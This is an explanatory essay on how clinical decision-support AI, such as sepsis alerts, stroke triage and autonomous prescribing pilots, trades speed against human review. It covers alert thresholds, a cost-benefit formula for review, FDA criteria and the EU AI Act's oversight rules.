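# AI in hospitals and other urgent civilian settings: balancing speed with accountability

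## How AI enters an urgent decision, and what checking it costs

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional a warning, a ranking or a recommendation about a particular patient. Researchers have built it since the 1970s, when a program called MYCIN used hand-written rules to recommend antibiotics for severe infections. Most newer systems learn patterns from the records of past patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that predict cardiac arrest, warn of sepsis and adjust breathing machines.

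Many of the decisions these tools inform are time-critical, meaning that a delay of minutes or hours can cause serious harm. A person who checks the output before anyone acts on it may catch a mistake, and can later explain what happened and why. But checking takes time, and sometimes the patient can't safely wait. The same conflict arises in running power grids and flying aircraft, often with much less time to decide.

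Sepsis is the most heavily studied case in hospitals. It is a disordered response to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and it kills about 11 million people a year worldwide. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they are started. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international treatment guidelines, recommends antibiotics within one hour for patients who are in shock or probably have sepsis, and within three hours for those who might have sepsis but are not in shock. But the fever and fast pulse seen in sepsis also occur in many other illnesses.

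### From the record to the antibiotic

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied a model called COMPOSER at two San Diego emergency departments. Before the model can assess a seventy-year-old woman with a cough and a racing pulse, for example, a triage nurse must enter her temperature and blood pressure. Her blood results follow when the laboratory has them. Once an hour, the software collects these data, along with her age, other illnesses and medicines, and a neural network turns them into a score for her risk of developing sepsis within four hours. If her record differs too much from those the model learned from, the software marks the case "indeterminate". If a nurse enters a reading just after the hourly run, the model may not use it for most of an hour.

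If the patient's score crosses the hospital's threshold, a warning appears, but only when a nurse opens the patient's chart. It lists the main factors behind the score, and the nurse can answer that infection is unlikely, that treatment is already in progress, or that a doctor will hear about it immediately. The first answer mutes the alert for eight hours and the other two for twelve, so a mistaken dismissal can cause hours of delay.

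A doctor then has to judge the result. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the system at Duke University Hospital, where a specialist nurse reads the chart remotely and phones the emergency physician about every patient at high risk. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed 15 of the nurses and physicians involved. Nurses who had little to go on often waited for more data before calling, and a physician who was busy resuscitating someone else might be out of reach for an hour or two. Physicians resented the interruptions, especially when they learned nothing new from the call. One had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call about sixty minutes later.

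Larger numbers come from TREWS, a sepsis system that five hospitals used over two years. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians recorded a verdict on 89% of its 31,591 alerts, a high rate for this kind of software. They recorded 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. These figures probably overstate the wait, since some clinicians had surely begun treatment before they filled in the form, but the delays are still considerable for a condition with a one-hour target.

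*The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality* (2026) separates recognition delay, from arrival to the order, from treatment delay, from the order to the start of treatment. In one children's emergency room, according to *Poor Compliance with Sepsis Guidelines in a Tertiary Care Children's Hospital*, the median time from triage to antibiotics was 135 minutes, and the longest part of it passed before anyone wrote the order. Staff then took a median of 7 minutes to obtain the drug and 17 to give it, mostly for preparation. Treatment delay was longer at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, where the median time from order to delivery was 42.5 minutes even for urgent orders, according to *Reducing Time to Antibiotic Delivery in Pediatric Patients with Suspected Sepsis*. An alert can shorten recognition delay, but it doesn't speed up the pharmacy.

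The nurse's response to the alert seems to matter a good deal. For an 80-year-old man with moderate other illness, Boussina and colleagues' statistical model estimates 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics if the nurse promises to notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspects no infection. Notifying a doctor probably doesn't account for the whole gap, since nurses presumably did so for patients who looked sicker.

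Making alerts easier to check can delay them. Clinicians who used TREWS wanted to see for themselves that something was wrong, so the developers held each alert until the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This gave up some of the early warning the software was meant to provide, but it meant a doctor could verify the alert at the bedside.

### Informing, reordering, recommending, acting

A sepsis score warns a clinician and leaves the next step open. Other tools reorder a queue. Software that reads brain scans for blocked arteries can notify the stroke team early, which moves that patient forward. One such product, Viz.ai, detects about 78% of large blockages, according to *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026). A doctor still sees everyone in the end, but patients who drop down the list wait longer, and the new order can take effect before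 any person has approved it.

Some tools recommend a particular step. The AI Clinician, a research system that Hadweh and colleagues discuss, suggests doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Other tools act, carrying out the step themselves, as closed-loop ventilators do when they change a patient's breathing support.

How closely a person checks is a separate choice. In *review before action*, a person checks the output before it takes effect. Duke used a strict version, in which no patient went onto the treatment list until the attending physician had independently confirmed the need. In *review after action*, the output takes effect at once and a person later checks all cases or a sample. In *autonomous action*, the system carries out a step itself without a person approving that case first, and the hospital may or may not review it later.

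In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on power, transport and other critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish between a supervisor who can override the machine and a gatekeeper who must approve its actions before it can proceed. They accept full automation for low-risk work and for jobs people are too slow to do, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds. Sepsis is harder to place because it falls in between. A doctor has time to look, but people disagree about how much of that time to spend.

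The American Medical Informatics Association, a professional society, wants the heaviest regulation for systems that act directly on patient data. Its *Proposed Policy Positions* notes that tools whose output goes through a clinician generally count as lower risk. This is true only to the extent that clinicians catch the tools' errors, and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, gives some reason to doubt that they will.

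### Where to set the threshold

An alert's sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and its positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. When a hospital lowers the alert threshold, the system flags more patients who have the condition, but also more who don't.

A small study of newborns in intensive care, *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations*, shows the trade-off clearly because it applies two cut-offs to the same 191 episodes of suspected sepsis. Of these, 21 turned out to be sepsis.

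| Cut-off | Episodes flagged | True sepsis among them | False alarms | Sepsis missed | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 47 | 15 | 32 | 6 | 71.4% | 31.9% |
| 6.0 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 23.8% | 38.5% |

The higher cut-off gives staff 24 fewer false alarms but misses ten more infected babies. Somebody at the hospital has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, because mathematics alone can't determine how bad a missed infection is compared with an unnecessary work-up.

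Sepsis is much rarer among adults in an emergency department, which lowers the positive predictive value of even a fairly good model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial, in which a model scores live patients while staff cannot see the output. The trial tested the second version of the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, which produced a new score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of 198,494 hospital visits. At a threshold of 9 on a scale of 0 to 100, the model flagged 82.4% of visits with sepsis (its sensitivity) and 19.3% of visits without it. For every 1,000 visits, about 29 involve sepsis, and the model flags 24 of those and about 187 of the other 971. A doctor who responds to all 211 alerts will find sepsis in roughly one of nine. The median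 warning time was 3.4 hours.

A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the same Epic version at four US health systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using that version. To reach 60% sensitivity, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. The positive predictive value at those settings ranged from 13% to 26%.

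Even these figures understate how often staff see false alerts, because they count each patient once while the software scores the same patient repeatedly. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a positive predictive value of 14.5% per hospital stay, or six false alerts for each true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, it fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. False alerts at this rate cause alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after many false or unhelpful ones. Hospitals often respond by muting repeat alerts, but in the same study muting for eight hours left the model barely better than chance at predicting who would develop sepsis, probably because early false alerts suppressed later, useful ones.

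### When a check is worth its delay

One can write the trade-off as an inequality. Compare two policies for the same tool: let its output take effect at once, or have a person review each output first. Review before action pays when

**p · c · H > t · d + w**

Here *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *H* is the harm from acting on a wrong output. Their product is the average harm that review prevents per case. On the other side, *t* is the number of minutes review takes, and *d* is the harm from each minute of delay, averaged over all cases, including the many in which the output was right and the check changed nothing. The last term, *w*, is the average harm per case from reviewers overruling correct outputs.

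In an invented example, 5% of outputs are wrong (p = 0.05), the reviewer catches 60% of them (c = 0.6), and acting on a wrong one does 10 units of harm (H = 10). Review then prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.30 units of harm per case. If it takes ten minutes (t = 10), each minute adds 0.02 units of harm (d = 0.02), and wrongful overruling adds 0.05 (w = 0.05), review causes 0.25 units, slightly less than it prevents. If time pressure cuts the catch rate to 40%, review prevents only 0.20 units but still causes 0.25, and the hospital would do better without it. The break-even catch rate is 50%.

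In practice, *t* and *c* rise and fall together. A reviewer who rushes catches fewer errors but also delays the patient less. With the same invented figures, a five-minute check that catches 40% of errors prevents 0.20 units of harm and adds 0.15, which leaves the same net benefit as the ten-minute check that catches 60%. The case for review fails when a long wait is followed by a hurried check. If the doctor takes an hour to reach, as sometimes happened at Duke, the added harm rises to 1.25 units, and even a reviewer who caught every error would prevent only 0.50.

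At the setting COMPOSER's developers chose for 80% sensitivity, earlier work put the positive predictive value of its sepsis alerts at 20.1%, so about four in five alerts concern a patient without sepsis. If the alert itself triggered antibiotics, *p* would be about 0.8, and review would be worthwhile even if each needless course did only modest harm. Delay would mainly hurt the one flagged patient in five who has sepsis, which lowers the average *d*. This partly explains why all three hospital systems above put a clinician between the alert and the drug.

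The quantity *d* is the hardest to estimate. Dutta and colleagues cite earlier research that associates each hour of delayed treatment with 4% higher mortality, but that average hides large differences between patients. In *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025) sorted 34,087 emergency patients with suspected sepsis by their predicted risk. Among those with probable sepsis at the San Diego hospitals, mortality was lower when antibiotics came within an hour of triage. Among those with only possible sepsis and a low risk of shock, mortality was about the same whether antibiotics came early or late, so the delay from a careful check may do these patients almost no harm.

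These are associations, and raw comparisons can make faster treatment look harmful even when it helps. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* reports that in 24 Norwegian emergency departments, 13.6% of patients who received antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who received them two to three hours after admission. The most likely reason is that staff treat the sickest patients fastest. Gross and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and organ failure, which reduces this bias but cannot fully remove it.

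The inequality also omits patients whom the model never flags, because it covers only the outputs that reach a reviewer. It does not count the harm to a patient whose treatment stops while the physician takes a call about someone else. And it adds up harm without distinguishing who bears it or who must account for it. A patient may have a claim to an explanation of why a doctor gave or withheld a drug, whether or not the explanation would have changed the outcome, and somebody may owe an answer when things go wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating decisions to machines blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. Having a clinician sign off on each case does not necessarily solve this. AMIA argues that a clinician sees too little during one encounter to be the only safeguard, and that the organisation must also be accountable.

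There are roughly three views about what to do. Some people think a clinician must be able to judge every recommendation before it takes effect, because otherwise nobody has really made the decision. Others would let a system that has passed adequate tests act alone wherever waiting for a person does more harm than the system's errors. A third group puts less weight on the moment of decision and thinks the companies that make these tools and the hospitals that install them should answer for the errors, regardless of who approved the recommendation.

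## The view that a clinician must be able to judge every recommendation

A prediction model uses only what staff have measured and entered, and the person at the bedside usually knows more. The daughter of the seventy-year-old woman with a cough and a racing pulse may mention that her mother's heart has raced like this for years, or that her mother's last course of antibiotics put her in intensive care. The woman may have told her doctor that she doesn't want aggressive treatment. The record may contain none of this when the software computes her score. The record can also lag behind the doctor's thinking. The Duke physician whose orders for blood cultures set off phone calls was probably being alerted to something he or she already suspected and had acted on.

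The doctor also has a duty to the individual patient. A hospital sets one alert threshold for all patients, but the right trade-off may be different for a woman who reacts badly to the usual drug. Somebody has to be able to notice this and depart from the recommendation.

If a patient dies, the family, a medical board or a court can ask the doctor what happened. To answer, the doctor must have seen the grounds for the recommendation and weighed them against the patient's condition. A doctor who merely clicked "accept" can report only that they followed the software's recommendation. On this view, approval is a formality unless the clinician can see what the recommendation rests on, knows enough to assess it, has time to do so and is free to refuse.

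Supporters can hold this view without believing that doctors are usually right when they disagree with the software. They think a patient is entitled to a decision made by someone who understood it, even if doctors sometimes overrule good advice. The view is less clear about what should happen when there is no time to judge. A hospital could give up the tool, make the patient wait, or rely on some other safeguard, which is the approach US law takes.

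### The four criteria in US law

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is ordinarily a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require a maker to submit evidence before selling one. In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA explains how it reads the exemption in guidance that Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

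1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
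4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern what goes into the software. Software that analyses a scan or a heart tracing fails them, while software that uses a radiologist's written report or a single blood pressure reading can meet them. Repeated readings can count as a "pattern", as in the FDA's example of software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen levels to spot patients who are getting worse. A sepsis model that follows the same measurements hourly could therefore fail criterion 1, regardless of its other features.

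Criterion 4 puts this view into law. The reasoning is that a doctor who can check the basis for the software's recommendations is a safeguard, so the government doesn't need to regulate the software. To help makers meet the criterion, the FDA recommends that they describe in plain language what data the software needs, how they developed the algorithm, which patients' data they used to train it, and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for the patient. This much information can easily overwhelm a busy reader, and in the 2026 version of its guidance the FDA asks makers to put the most useful information first.

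Software can fail the criterion even when the clinician has plenty of time. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision isn't urgent, but the FDA counts the software as a device because the doctor can't tell which facts from the record it used, whether the developers kept their validation data separate from their training data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

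The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a town hall for industry on 11 March, extends the same reasoning to large language models. Software built on one may qualify if it gives the professional enough information to review the recommendation independently. When asked what usability evidence would show this, the FDA replied that it had no specific recommendations, though it may request such evidence in doubtful cases. This leaves a gap between the statute and the view behind it, because the statute's criterion is what the maker intends a clinician to be able to do, not whether clinicians manage it on a night shift.

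### How urgency moved from the third criterion to the fourth

None of the four criteria mentions urgency, but in its first final guidance, in September 2022, the FDA interpreted criterion 3 as excluding software for time-critical decisions. Critics objected that the FDA had added a condition Congress never wrote, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. In revised guidance issued on 6 January 2026, the FDA considers urgency under criterion 4 instead of criterion 3.

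Under criterion 4, exempt software must let a professional review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA argues that someone facing an urgent task is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to do that, so software for urgent tasks fails the criterion and is a device. The FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse, since the user can't adequately consider other information.

The FDA's original January guidance still mentioned urgency in places under the old heading. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), which the law firm Cooley published on 20 January, therefore describes the FDA's concern as spanning both criteria. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance without the leftover wording about time-critical decisions, and at the March town hall its staff confirmed that urgency now counts only under criterion 4.

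Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent software remains the same. This seems right about which products the FDA will treat as devices, but the agency now has to defend a different claim. It previously had to maintain, under criterion 3, that advice given in a hurry was not a "recommendation". Now it needs to claim only that people in a hurry can't check the advice, as criterion 4 requires, and evidence about a particular tool could disprove that.

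The move also matters because the FDA relaxed criterion 3 at the same time. In 2022 it said exempt software had to offer a list of options, partly because the statute uses the plural "recommendations". It now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single answer, if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Tools for urgent decisions can't benefit from this change because they fail criterion 4.

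The FDA illustrates the distinction with pairs of examples. In each pair below, the concession covers only the software on the left.

| Subject | Device rules not enforced | Still under FDA oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative care or referral to a surgeon | Recommends care for acute back pain after trauma or in another emergency |
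| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death and complications at 90 days and one year, to help with planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate escalation |

In their town hall slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) attribute all three results on the right to criterion 4. The heart disease pair is the clearest comparison because the two examples have the same inputs and type of output and differ only in time horizon.

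The FDA lists sepsis and stroke alarms as devices because they give a specific diagnostic output and support a time-critical decision. Many stroke products would be devices anyway, because they read brain scans and so fail criterion 1 however much time the doctor has. But some software uses the radiologist's reported findings, rather than the image itself, to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The FDA considers this a device too, because the output is specific and the decision is urgent.

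For example, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can be exempt, but software that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote for those at high risk is a device.

The result for infections is odder. The FDA will not enforce device rules against software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use, but a sepsis alarm is a device. A doctor might consult both about the same patient within the hour. The FDA presumably has a less urgent choice of antibiotic in mind, so much depends on the use the maker declares.

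### What happens to an urgent tool

A product classed as a device can still be sold, usually after premarket notification, known as 510(k), in which the maker shows the FDA that the product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA's review makes up for the one the doctor has no time to do. Device regulation is meant to lower *p*, the share of wrong outputs in the inequality for when a check is worth its delay, where *c*, the share of those errors a reviewer catches, is likely to be low.

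The four criteria also do not require doctors to spend longer on the software's output. Once the FDA has cleared a stroke alert, the stroke team can act on it as quickly as it likes. Citing the FDA as an authority for compulsory review before action would therefore be a mistake. Congress left software unregulated only if clinicians can judge its recommendations; if they cannot, the law regulates the software.

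The guidance also creates no legally enforceable duties of its own. It sets out how the FDA interprets the statute, so a sepsis alert did not become illegal when the FDA listed it as a device. FDA authorisation has been uneven. The agency authorised Viz.ai's stroke software in 2018 and Sepsis ImmunoScore, Prenosis's tool for estimating a patient's risk of sepsis, in 2024. Epic's original sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without authorisation.

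The FDA has not relaxed its requirements for software that reads scans. A petition in October 2025 asked it to exempt some radiology products from premarket notification, including software that triages scans and notifies staff. The FDA refused in April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after a product goes on sale. It also rejected the argument that past clearances of similar devices made further review unnecessary.

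### The industry's objections and the FDA's reply

The CDS Coalition, whose members include software developers, healthcare providers, insurers and patient groups, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the 2022 guidance. According to Al-Faruque (2023), in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, the coalition mainly argued that if software is transparent enough for users to reach their own conclusions, the state boards that oversee medical practice, rather than the FDA, should handle any errors those users make.

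The coalition's argument also treats the clinician as the responsible judge, and uses that to argue for less regulation. The argument is quite strong for slow decisions. It is weaker for urgent ones, because transparency helps only clinicians who have time to read what is disclosed. The coalition nevertheless asked the FDA to clarify that software would not automatically count as a device because it supports a time-critical decision, according to *Trade Group Pushes Back on FDA's Clinical Decision Support Guidance* by Epstein Becker Green, the law firm that filed the petition.

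Fox reports in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* that the coalition also argued that the FDA's own records showed no public health problem for the guidance to solve. The EHR Association, which represents suppliers of electronic records, had a separate complaint. It pointed out that hospitals often create and configure alerts themselves, so it was unclear who had to comply when a hospital used a supplier's system to run its own alert. This is a fair question for sepsis alerts, since the threshold a hospital picks can change the number of false alarms severalfold.

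The FDA denied the petition on 17 January 2025. Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) summarises its reply. The agency said it had followed the plain language of the statute and given meaning to each word Congress chose, including the plural "recommendations". It answered the charge that it was impeding new products by saying that "innovation is meaningless" without assurance that devices are safe and effective. On the same day it rejected a second petition, which argued that the guidance restricted doctors' professional speech.

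A year later the FDA loosened its recently defended positions on single recommendations and risk scores, as the National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026) notes. For urgent decisions, the FDA changed the legal basis for its position but reached the same result.

Critics also question the FDA's evidence. The agency cites one source for its statements about automation bias, a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings from a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley objects that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones, and that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their work. In an April 2024 letter, Senator Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the Senate HELP Committee, had already asked the agency what evidence on automation bias it had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients.

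One twenty-year-old aviation paper is weak evidence for a rule that covers every hospital in the country. The claim about automation bias may still be true, and experiments on clinicians can test it directly. The FDA also has an argument that doesn't depend on automation bias, which is that even a sceptical doctor can't review the grounds for a recommendation without time to read them.

This argument depends on how little time is too little, and Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time critical." Cooley took the guidance to cover recommendations that need a response within about 24 hours. At the town hall, however, the FDA said that a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail criterion 4. It added that neither use in acute care nor use on intensive care patients is enough to make software a device, and that some alerts may be exempt. The test is whether the professional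 has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

That test is sensible, but a decision can be urgent and still leave time for a check, because delay can be dangerous over a period of hours while a check takes only minutes. In the silent trial of Epic's second sepsis model, the median warning time was 3.4 hours, which is ample time to read a chart. By that measure, many sepsis alerts leave time for independent review, although the FDA treats the whole category as time-critical.

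The FDA could reply that during one patient's 3.4 hours, the doctor must also care for everyone else in the department and deal with a stream of false alerts. I think this reply is good, though limited.

 It does mean that the answer depends on how many patients each doctor has that night, which a developer writing a label can't know.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if a clinician is able to review it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires effective human oversight of systems that are already regulated as high-risk.

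Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it properly while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires a hospital or other deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

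Neither article requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. The drafters did require this for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The lack of a similar rule for medical software therefore looks deliberate. Article 14 requires someone who can override the machine but leaves open whether its actions must wait for permission, which fits Sharma and Pursiainen's distinction between a supervisor and a gatekeeper. It also requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which gives a hospital some room to treat a stroke alert differently from a discharge plan.

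These duties do not apply yet. The 2024 text would have applied them from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. The new start date depends on how the Act classifies the system.

| Use | How the Act classes it | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying emergency calls, dispatching ambulances and triaging emergency patients | Stand-alone high-risk use, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
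| Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic | Stand-alone high-risk use, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale | AI in regulated products, Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the 2027 date for stand-alone systems, and the National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among those systems. The 2028 date comes from Modulos, which sells AI governance software. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an outside assessment under EU device law, so a sepsis or stroke tool will usually belong in the last row.

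In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). The Act applies to Section A products alongside their own safety laws, but most of it, including Article 14, does not apply directly to products in Section B. The EU must instead write comparable requirements into the laws for those products. If the EU adopts the proposal, the oversight that a hospital must provide for a sepsis model will depend largely on future device rules.

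According to Modulos, high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using a sepsis tool from before August 2028 that never has to meet Article 14, as long as its maker does not significantly change the design.

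## The view that tested systems should act alone when delay does harm

Article 14 assumes that a competent person is present to oversee the machine. When someone collapses at a railway station, there may be nobody nearby who can read a heart tracing, and the patient may die before a paramedic arrives. In such cases, some people would let a system act alone once it has passed adequate tests.

People can hold this view without believing that machines are better than doctors in general. By the inequality for when a check is worth its delay, review before action is not worthwhile when *t · d + w* exceeds *p · c · H*. On a narrow task the system may rarely be wrong, which makes *p* small, and the reviewer may be too rushed to catch the errors that remain, which makes *c* small. Each minute of waiting may do a lot of harm, which makes *d* large. If no clinician is available, *t* is the days or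 weeks until the patient can see one.

Supporters also argue that people can still be held accountable when a system acts alone. They say a doctor who approves forty recommendations an hour hardly decides anything, and the signature mainly makes it easier to blame the doctor later. If the machine openly acts on its own, attention turns to the people who tested it, sold it and switched it on.

### Machines that already act alone

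The most familiar example is the automated external defibrillator. A bystander sticks two pads on the chest of someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. The device analyses the heart's electrical rhythm and prepares a shock only if it detects ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, or certain very fast rhythms. By the usual estimate, each minute without a shock or chest compressions cuts the chance of survival by 7 to 10%. Waiting five minutes for an expert to confirm the rhythm could reduce that chance by a third or more.

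Most models have a button that the bystander must press to give the shock. The button is there so that someone makes sure nobody is touching the patient, and fully automatic models do without it. Pressing it isn't a review of the device's decision, because the bystander can't judge the rhythm. The main safeguards are that rescuers attach the pads only to people who appear to be in cardiac arrest, which excludes almost everyone whom a shock could hurt, and that the threshold for giving a shock is cautious. Under the American Heart Association's performance goals from 1997, a device should detect more than 90% of clear cases of fibrillation but leave more than 99% of normal rhythms alone.

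Automated insulin delivery involves far more decisions. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose, typically every five minutes, and software raises, lowers or suspends the flow from an insulin pump. That is up to 288 adjustments a day, and no doctor could approve them all. A clinician chooses the initial settings, and in most systems the patient still tells the software about meals. The software limits how much insulin it will give, and goes back to a preset rate if it loses the sensor's signal. Too much insulin can kill, but each adjustment is small and the next reading arrives within minutes, so the software can correct many of its own mistakes before they do damage.

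Screening for diabetic eye disease is less urgent, but many patients never see an eye specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that gives a screening result without a clinician reading the images. A worker at an ordinary clinic photographs the back of each eye, and the software recommends either a visit to a specialist or another test in a year. If the pictures are too poor, it gives no result. The FDA limited its use to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. In the main trial, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) found that the software detected the disease in 87.2% of patients who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not.

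A specialist examines the patients IDx-DR refers and can catch its false alarms. Nobody checks its negative results, so about one in eight patients with the disease is wrongly cleared for a year. This is tolerable mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly and some of these patients would otherwise not have been screened.

By the standard these devices set, a sepsis model should not order antibiotics, since roughly four in five of COMPOSER's alerts concern patients without sepsis. It could more plausibly order a blood test, because a needless test does little harm and the result could be ready by the time the doctor arrives. Stroke software works similarly when it alerts the specialist team before anyone has read the scan. The case for autonomy therefore depends less on the disease's urgency than on which step the machine takes and whether somebody can still undo it.

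### When the alternative is no doctor

Regulators usually compare a device with a competent doctor who is present and paying attention. ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, argues that this is often the wrong comparison. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group wants the FDA to compare each tool with the care patients would realistically get without it. In rural areas and poor city neighbourhoods, that may mean a six-month waiting list or no care at all.

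This seems right as a point about harm. A tool that misses 10% of cases may be much better than nothing in a clinic with no doctor, even if it is a bad substitute for a specialist. But a maker can usually sell the same product to such clinics and to well-staffed hospitals. A regulator who judged it against no care at all might approve something that those hospitals then use to replace doctors. Patients in poorer areas might also be left indefinitely with a tool that nobody would accept elsewhere. The regulator could authorise the tool only for places or patients without timely access to a doctor, but someone would then have to enforce that limit.

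### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing how to gradually withdraw doctors from AI prescribing. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for a company for a limited time if the company accepts conditions and reporting requirements. Neither of the prescribing pilots described here is an emergency use, but a hospital could adapt their method of reducing review in stages to urgent work.

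In October 2026 Utah let software from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The company calls this a first in the United States. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot runs for one year. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the service starts at $4.99 a month. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the stages of review.

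| Patients | What a physician does | Type of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Before action |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards | After action |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | After action, sample only |

The other company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions. Under the pilot that Utah announced in January 2026, its software can renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. The list excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software handles that class on its own. The software is also meant to pass uncertain cases to a physician. A renewal is an easier decision than a first prescription because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it.

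Before the pilot, Doctronic gave the state a comparison of its software with doctors on 500 urgent-care cases. The company said their treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time. This is encouraging but only partly relevant, because choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking an existing medication. The doctors' plans could also have been wrong. It will be more useful to know how often, and why, the reviewing physicians refuse renewals that the software would have issued.

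Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the software's decisions, which is unusual. With this insurance, there should be money to compensate an injured patient, and the insurer has a reason to watch the error rate. But it doesn't settle in advance whom a court would hold at fault.

Utah seems comfortable with the approach. In October it added pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans as well as for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

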